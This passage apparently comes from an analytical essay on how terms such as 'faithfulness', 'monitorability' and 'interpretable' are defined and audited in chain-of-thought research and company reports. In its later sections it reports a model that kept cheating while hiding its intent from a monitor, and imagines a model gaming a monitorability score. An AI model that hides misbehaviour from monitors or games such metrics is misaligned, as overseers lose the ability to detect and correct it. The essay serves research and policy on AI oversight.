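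| Reading it adds something to watching actions | Uplift | Monitoring results with actions only, reasoning only, and both |

This separates what the Forum had combined. Davies and Bearman also reject using one overall score for faithfulness, because no single test detects every way reasoning can be unfaithful.

Davies and Bearman started with 21 candidate measures from research papers, company reports and other sources. They scored each from 1 to 5 on how informative it was, whether a measurement method existed, whether outsiders could verify the result, how easily developers could collect it, and how likely developers were to agree to publish it. Access to raw reasoning scored highest, with 22 out of 25. They then mostly chose the best candidate for each condition, and broke two ties in favour of the more direct measure. They added architecture, which scored only 17, because a model might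 keep writing a chain of thought while depending on it less.

The method favours information that companies are willing to publish. Training pressure on the chain of thought, which Davies and Bearman call the best-documented cause of obscured reasoning, got full marks for informativeness but a total of only 12, because outsiders cannot check it and companies keep it secret. The chosen indicators can therefore show that monitorability is falling, but not why. Some of the choices were also close. Detection scored 19 points, one more than a record of real incidents in which a model got past its monitor, and the scoring scale defines only its two ends. Davies and Bearman say the exact rankings are only indicative.

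A more basic objection is to the chain itself, in which Davies and Bearman argue that later conditions no longer matter once an earlier one fails. This is doubtful for faithfulness, because a mostly false account of a diagnosis can still contain the one sentence that a monitor needs. Lewis-Lim and colleagues had also seen faithfulness fall while monitorability barely changed. A developer who assumed that monitoring broke down at the first failed condition could fix the wrong problem.

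### The audit of three companies

Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026 against these indicators. All three companies got full marks for uplift and partial marks for the other four. No company reports the full set, but each indicator has been reported by at least one of them, so Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting all five is feasible.

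A company could receive a "partial" rating for testing in only one area, for publishing in a research paper instead of a system card, or for releasing summaries instead of raw data. Google DeepMind received one for faithfulness because its researchers have studied the subject elsewhere, although its safety reports do not systematically include faithfulness tests.

The companies also define and test the same properties differently. Google DeepMind reports legibility on the scale that Davies and Bearman recommend, while the other two use their own measures. For faithfulness, Anthropic publishes scores for "unfaithful thinking" from an automated audit of its models' behaviour. Readers cannot use even the full marks for uplift to rank the companies, because the three use different tasks, conditions and scores. Davies and Bearman want evaluators with access to more than public documents, such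 as those who work inside the companies, to repeat the audit.

The recommendations specify what information to disclose but leave the choice of test to developers, partly on the advice of consulted researchers, some of whom work at AI companies. Leaving that choice open makes the scores harder to game and lets methods improve, but two companies could follow the recommendations fully and still publish figures that nobody can compare.

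### OpenAI's tests in another company's report

Some developers have adopted the tests that Guan and colleagues made public. The AI company Reflection released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) includes results from those tests.

For tests of influence, Reflection sampled 30 responses to each question with the added material and 30 without. It used 18 of each to decide whether the material affected the model, and the remaining 12 of each to score the monitor. If the model gives the suggested answer in 14 of 18 responses with the suggestion and 6 of 18 without it, the gap is 44 percentage points. That is more than the 30 or so needed to rule out chance, so the question stays. If the counts are 10 and 6, the gap is only 22 points and the question is dropped. The score therefore covers only fairly strong influences.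 Using the same responses for both steps would favour questions where luck had exaggerated the influence, which would make the monitor seem to miss more than it did.

Beam scored about 0.90 when an authority figure had endorsed a planted answer, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash, another open-weight model. Both scored low on whether a monitor could tell that the model had changed an ethical judgement to agree with the user. Reflection concluded that there was "no material erosion" of monitorability. However, Beam had no predecessor, so comparing it with a rival cannot show whether monitorability had eroded.

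Reflection defines monitorability as the ability to audit what a model has done. It also wants high "controllability", by which it means people's ability to intervene in a model's behaviour. OpenAI uses the same word for a model's control over its own reasoning, which it wants to be low. A regulator comparing the two companies' claims about controllability could easily draw the opposite of the right conclusion.

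### Who sets the common meaning

OpenAI wrote the tests, chose the score, supplied the monitor and owned the model it judged. It can also add tests, including one that is set in its own code and that outsiders could hardly run. Policy researchers also borrow from companies. In July, the proposal now led by Davies and Bearman measured readability by the share of tokens in human language. The updated version uses a 0-to-4 scale, citing work by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

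This is reasonable, because the companies' researchers did much of the early work and published it. Other researchers don't have to accept their version. The monitorability score in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* comes from a different set of tests, MonitorBench. For some tests, *The First Few Tokens Matter* reports the geometric mean instead of its square, so a monitor that scores 0.72 in OpenAI's system would score 0.85 in the paper's.

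Public bodies and lawyers use broader definitions. The AI Security Institute's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026), a second article dated December 2, defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it works as intended. So a model that wrote no reasoning could still be monitorable if its actions were obvious, but the Forum's tests would have no text to score. In legal commentary, Winter's *Suspicious Minds* (2026) argues that "unmonitorable AI" undermines accountability.

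Star's critics asked who can change the common version of a boundary object and who can refuse it. Here, anyone can write a different definition, but only the companies can decide who tests their most advanced models, and how. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra before its release, and could see the model's chain of thought for two of them. It had no access to Sol's chain of thought, so it could not compare how often Astra and Sol reasoned about being tested, and had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 instead.

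## Where shared terms distort research

A shared word can lead people to a conclusion their evidence does not support, as "function" did in the ENCODE dispute. AI researchers have had similar trouble. Some treat readable reasoning as if it were a true explanation, and some use "mechanistic" for a group of people as well as a method. Words from psychology can bring in assumptions about people. Training can remove the visible signs of misbehaviour without removing the misbehaviour.

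### Readable reasoning as interpretability

A chain of thought that people can read may not show how the system reached its decision. If a system is called "interpretable" just because it prints one, many readers will assume that it does.

In July 2025, Barez and colleagues estimated how often papers described chain of thought as interpretable. They took the 1,000 most recent papers from a preprint server, up to 5 June 2025, that were at least eight pages long and had "CoT", "chain-of-thought" or "chain-based reasoning" in the abstract. A program selected the four passages of each paper that seemed most relevant, and OpenAI's GPT-4o used them to classify the paper. It labelled 24.4% of the papers as presenting chain of thought as a way to make their own model or dataset interpretable, and another 3.4% as only mentioning it as an interpretable technique.

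The instructions to GPT-4o began with the statement that chain of thought is not interpretable and that "some papers still" say it is, which could have biased the model toward finding such claims. When the researchers classified the 100 newest papers themselves, they agreed with GPT-4o on 83% and found a false positive rate of only 5%, which suggests that the wording did little harm.

In November 2026, Barez and colleagues published a stricter count for the same period. GPT-4o now read a longer set of excerpts and judged how much each paper depended on the claim:

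| How the paper uses the chain of thought | Share |
|---|---|
| No claim about interpretability, or only a passing one | 63.1% |
| Shows the text to people as an explanation, but the main results don't depend on it | 15.2% |
| Treats the text as an account of the model's computation, as part of the main method | 18.6% |
| Relies on the text for safety, such as detecting deception | 3.1% |

The last two rows add up to 21.7%. This figure counts papers whose central claims need a system to be interpretable, while the earlier 24.4% counts papers that call a system interpretable, so the lower figure is not a correction of the higher one. Figures for particular fields are less stable. Autonomous vehicles were at 63% (17 of 27 papers) in the earlier count, and autonomous robots were at 38% (14 of 37) in the later one. Medical AI stayed at about 40%.

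Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical example of the harm. A self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies them as a road sign, and the chain of thought reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who trust the text will look for a fault in detection when the fault is in classification.

Barez and colleagues are less convincing when they say that the claims in both of the last two rows would fail if the text were unfaithful. A monitor can still work with a partly false account, so the 31 papers in the last row need evidence that their monitors work rather than evidence of faithfulness. Barez and colleagues object to using one property as a stand-in for another, but here they come close to doing so themselves. They do recommend that people keep using chains of thought for monitoring.

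Their definition of "faithful" also changed between the two versions. In 2025 an explanation had to be "procedurally correct" as well as accurate, so a true account of bad reasoning would not have counted as faithful. The 2026 version says sound reasoning is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly, but a few lines later lists soundness among properties that are "jointly necessary". If one team's definition can shift this much, different teams can easily mean different things by the word.

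The best reply is the 2024 forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, in which nostalgebraist argues that studies of unfaithfulness do not justify a general distrust of chains of thought, and that reading one has "striking advantages" over other ways of interpreting a model. Barez and colleagues' own account of the alternatives supports the second claim. In their account, methods that trace a network's activity in detail are hard to apply to large models, and methods that need less compute, such as probes, may show only correlations.

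The reply is a good reason to use the text as evidence, but it does not make "interpretable" the right word. The developers of a medical system can truthfully say that it writes out steps for a doctor to check, but they need further tests before claiming that those steps produced the diagnosis.

The sample ends a month before Korbak and colleagues published their paper on monitorability, so it cannot show whether having a separate word for monitoring has made researchers more careful about the word "interpretable".

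### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Interpretability researchers disagree about the name of their own field. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four things that people mean by "mechanistic interpretability":

- research that finds chains of cause and effect inside a network
- any research on a network's internals, whether or not it tests causes
- research by a particular community, many of whose members came to the subject through concern about AI safety
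- all research on interpreting AI, and language models in particular

Induction heads are an example of the first meaning. Given the text "ABABA", a language model can predict "B" because one part of the network finds an earlier "A" and another identifies what came after it. Researchers can switch these parts off and see whether the prediction changes. A study that only correlates activity inside the network with certain words would fit the second meaning but not the first.

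The term "mechanistic" began as a useful distinction. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced it in 2020 to separate the tracing of circuits from most interpretability research of the time, which dealt with image recognition and typically highlighted the pixels that mattered most to a decision. In 2021 his circuits project turned to language models, where another community had already been studying the insides of networks for about five years and had run a popular workshop since 2018. In language research, the term therefore no longer marked a new method.

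The two groups had few chances to notice the overlap. Until mid-2023 the newcomers mostly shared their results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only meetings. Some opposed publishing at all because they feared the findings would speed up dangerous AI. The older group published at language conferences. Popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability often began their reading lists with work from 2021 or 2022, so new researchers might never learn of the earlier work.

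By then the newer field was hard to define by its methods. Neel Nanda, one of its leading researchers, wrote in a 2022 guide that the field "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and taste in research. He classed activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another, as mechanistic. But he did not class the paper he credited with the technique as mechanistic, even though that paper used it to edit a model's knowledge. Two other papers had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.

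When research communities are divided in this way, one repeats the other's mistakes. The older community had learned that a probe can seem to find information in a network that has learned nothing. In some badly designed studies, probes appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that newer methods inherit many of the same problems. Li and colleagues guarded against a related error by comparing their probes with classifiers given only the words.

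Saphra and Wiegreffe do not measure how much work was duplicated. Much of their evidence for the tension between the groups comes from social media posts. Both had published in the older tradition, although they discussed the paper with Olah and Nanda from the newer one. Their account is therefore good evidence that people used "mechanistic" in several ways, but weaker evidence of how much this slowed research.

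The label also had benefits. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newer community with making interpretability popular, and note that the label attracted students and funders. Many in the older community adopted it partly for that reason. By 2024 the groups were beginning to share speakers and conferences. A label can help researchers find colleagues, as long as readers don't assume it means a study tested causes.

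"Faithfulness" has not become a badge of this kind. Saphra and Wiegreffe count it among the terms whose meaning researchers debated in shared venues, where they distinguished "faithful" from "plausible". A smaller problem is that some researchers report a hint test as a measure of faithfulness and others as a measure of monitorability. Someone who searches for only one of these words could miss half of the relevant studies. Readers could also commit the jangle fallacy by assuming that the two measures differ because their names do, although the procedures are nearly the same.

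### Words from psychology

Other terms come from outside AI. In *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) argue that words such as "learning", "memory", "values" and "trust" bring assumptions about human beings into the rules organisations write for AI agents.

"Learning" is a clear example of a shared term that can mislead, because it is used for two different processes. During training, data changes a model's weights, so it is fair to say that the model learns. Once developers release an agent, its weights are usually fixed, though it may store notes from earlier sessions. A manager who hears that the agent "is learning from its interactions with you" may imagine an employee who gains judgement with experience, and give it more authority after six months without an incident, even though the network that reads those notes has not changed.

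Lasser-Chere and colleagues also discuss Microsoft's Bing Chat, which told a journalist in February 2023 that it loved him. Microsoft wrote that long conversations could make the model "confused" and limited their length. The researchers think this vocabulary made some solutions, such as software that detects when a model's outputs drift from their usual pattern, easier to see than others. They concede that limiting conversation length was defensible anyway, and that they cannot show that other words would have led to other decisions.

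Lasser-Chere and colleagues think the European Union's AI Act treats reliability as a character trait when it requires high-risk systems to "perform consistently" throughout their "lifecycle". This reading is more doubtful. Engineers use both terms about pumps and bridges, so the terms need not come from psychology. The practical warning still holds, since consistent behaviour under familiar conditions is weak evidence of how a system will behave under unfamiliar ones.

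Lasser-Chere and colleagues describe their work as a conceptual analysis, not an empirical study. Researchers could test part of it by describing the same incident to two groups of managers, using psychological terms with one group and technical terms with the other, and comparing the remedies each group chooses.

Replacement terms can carry assumptions too. Lasser-Chere and colleagues propose calling an agent's account of itself a "post-hoc mirage", because the process that produced the behaviour also produced the account. They are right that such an account is not independent evidence, but "mirage" suggests that it is uninformative. Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations predicted their behaviour slightly better than explanations from other models did. Developers also have good reason to inspect a model's code if the model writes "Let's hack".

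### Whether "faithfulness" is a counterfeit boundary object

Lasser-Chere and colleagues call such words counterfeit boundary objects. In their account, each group using one wrongly believes that the others interpret it the same way, whereas groups that share a genuine boundary object know that they interpret it differently.

Star and Griesemer did not require this awareness. A trapper who sold skins to Grinnell's museum could have assumed biologists meant the same thing by "species" as he did, and the label on the skin would have been just as useful. A hidden difference does harm only when someone's decision depends on it. The idea of a counterfeit is therefore more useful with a second condition, that the groups would act differently if they knew about the difference.

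Lasser-Chere and colleagues do not list "faithfulness" among their terms, and the closest they list is "explanation / self-report". Their account of borrowing also fits "faithfulness" poorly, because people call translations and copies faithful, as well as friends. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness by comparing an explanation with a process, without assuming anything about a self or feelings.

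The word "reasoning" in that definition is more likely to introduce the assumption they worry about. People often picture reasoning as a series of steps, and a chain of thought looks like one. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that a network works differently. Given 24 ÷ 3, it may retrieve the answer as a stored fact, match the sum to part of the eight times table and calculate the result, all at once. A text can describe only one step at a time, so someone who expects it to match a single hidden series of steps may be looking for a series that doesn't exist. Barez and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring only that a faithful text name the important causes and how they relate.

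Specialists such as Jacovi, Goldberg and Shah have openly complained that people use "faithfulness" inconsistently, so the term is unlikely to mislead them. It is more likely to mislead people who do not run the tests. A hospital that reads "faithfulness: 90%" might reasonably think that nine out of ten explanations are true, when the figure may mean that nine out of ten texts mention a planted hint. The hospital might then let doctors rely on the explanations, which it would not do if it knew how the developer had measured faithfulness.

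Nobody appears to have tested what each community believes about the others. Researchers could show the 900-token diagnosis to people from all three communities, ask whether it is faithful, and then ask how the other two communities would answer. Wrong predictions would be evidence of a difference that people hadn't noticed. If people gave different answers but predicted each other's correctly, that would show they already knew they disagreed.

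### When a penalty hides the warning

A sign of misbehaviour is most useful when training neither rewards nor punishes the sign itself. When Bowen Baker's group at OpenAI penalised a model for revealing that it was cheating, the model learned to hide its intention and kept cheating.

An invented example shows how such a penalty could mislead a developer. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts in a set of tasks and admits 90 of them in its reasoning. After a penalty on admissions, it takes 90 shortcuts and admits 30. The model takes only 10% fewer shortcuts, but the penalty seems to have worked because admissions have fallen by two-thirds. A monitor that relied entirely on admissions would miss 10 shortcuts before the penalty and 60 after it.

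The developer could discover this only by identifying shortcuts another way, such as checking the model's code, because counting admissions alone would give no warning.

A shared term could add to the problem if a regulator or customer demanded high "monitorability" scores. A developer might then reward a model for mentioning hints, and the model could most easily earn the reward by mentioning every hint, whether or not it affected the answer. "The professor suggests B, and I agree" would appear in almost every text. The model would score almost perfectly on a keyword search, but a reader could no longer tell which answers the professor's suggestion had changed.

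Developers may still have reason to train on the text. Sun and colleagues found that training on one test of faithfulness often improved scores on another, which would be unlikely if the models had only learned to pass the first. But Barez and colleagues report that Tanneru and colleagues had only partial success when they penalised inconsistent explanations during training. On complex problems, the models often went back to plausible explanations that had not caused the answer.

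These results are a reason to check any such training against a measure that was not used in it, preferably one based on what the model does. The Frontier Model Forum more simply advises developers to avoid training the text to "look nice". Following this advice avoids one kind of pressure on the text but leaves indirect ones, such as a reward for brevity.

### The case for standard definitions

One remedy is to agree on what the words mean. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) ranked a standard taxonomy ninth among the most cost-effective projects in AI security. The taxonomy would cover terms such as "alignment", "control" and "trustworthiness", but the paper did not discuss faithfulness or monitorability.

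The ranking came from a formula:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Fourteen experts at a workshop rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5, seven others rated the effort, and two researchers counted the projects already under way. Adding 1 to that count includes the proposed project, so it gets an equal share of the credit.

Gekker and colleagues converted the importance ratings before averaging them. A rating of 1 became −10, 2 became 0, 3 became 1, 4 became 10 and 5 became 100. The taxonomy's average importance was 15.2 and its cost-effectiveness was 0.51, so the formula's denominator must have been about 30. A national strategy to deter attacks on AI companies had an average importance of 46.9 but a cost-effectiveness of only 0.18, which implies a denominator of about 260. The taxonomy did well mainly because the experts expected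 it to be easy and few others were working on it.

Its place in the ranking is also fragile. The published average and spread match ten ratings: one 5, five 4s, two 3s and two 2s. If the person who gave the 5 had given a 4, the average would have fallen to 6.2 and the cost-effectiveness to about 0.21, well below the top ten. The taxonomy had the tenth-highest score and rose to ninth because Gekker and colleagues moved a higher-scoring project to their separate list of the most important ones. The ranking is therefore little more than a sign that some experts think the work is worth doing.

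Gekker and colleagues argue that funders, researchers and policymakers who use words differently will miss chances to work together. Their example is "AI security", which can mean protecting AI systems from hackers or the effect of AI on national security. OpenAI and Reflection use "controllability" for different things, so a law that required companies to report it would produce numbers that nobody could compare, unless the law defined the word.

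The Gene Ontology shows that a field can agree on definitions and keep revising them. Gekker and colleagues propose something similar, a living glossary that records multiple definitions when a term has more than one. They also suggest surveying how people use the terms and testing whether new definitions improve understanding. Such testing is unusual and valuable, because a definition that satisfies a committee may still mislead a journalist.

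### The case against settling them early

The opposing view is that an early standard can entrench a mistake. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) make the most general version of this argument in *Should attention be all we need?*, which is about methods rather than words. They ask whether it is good for machine learning that the transformer has replaced so many other designs.

Fishman and Hancox-Li argue that physics has a reason for unification and that machine learning lacks a comparable one. All matter consists of the same few kinds of particle, so physicists can expect one theory to cover many different things. Machine learning researchers, they argue, adopted transformers for their results, not because intelligence has been shown to work that way.

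The same question applies to a standard test of faithfulness. The current tests seem to measure partly different things, rather than the same thing with varying success, because training models to respond to planted mistakes often made them do worse on the paraphrase test. If so, choosing one test as the standard would mean no longer measuring some of those things.

Fishman and Hancox-Li also warn of path dependency, in which early choices make later alternatives harder to pursue. One of their examples is the spiking network, whose units respond only when their inputs change, as real neurons do. Researchers have known of the idea since the 1990s, and it could save energy, but it runs poorly on standard hardware and never became popular. Early choices of test could also make better tests harder to adopt. Once hundreds of studies report hint tests, researchers who use a better test will have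 no earlier results to compare theirs with.

Gentner similarly argued that cognitive science would have missed neural networks if it had settled early on symbols. Using several imperfect tests can also guard against the errors of any one of them. Young used two classifiers and found that the rankings of models depended on the method, which a single agreed classifier would have hidden.

This view also has a weakness. Having many tests lets a company choose the one that makes its model look best, and gives outsiders no way to tell real disagreement from carelessness. Gentner's defence of many theories concerned scientists who could take decades to compare them, but a company may decide within weeks whether to release a model.

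The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Gekker and colleagues themselves warn against "premature standardization" and say that a definition cannot settle a real disagreement about goals. Barez and colleagues want researchers to report tests of faithfulness alongside any claim that depends on it, but do not specify which tests. Li and colleagues' licensing statement likewise requires researchers to name the property and the evidence, but not to use a particular test.

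There is still disagreement about whether company reports can wait until researchers agree on what faithfulness is. A regulator could require every developer to run one fixed version of a test and name the published result after the procedure, such as "share of hinted answers whose reasoning mentions the hint". Companies' figures would then be comparable while researchers continued to debate the definition. The regulator would still have to replace the test when developers learned to train for it, and results from each new test would not be comparable with those of earlier models.
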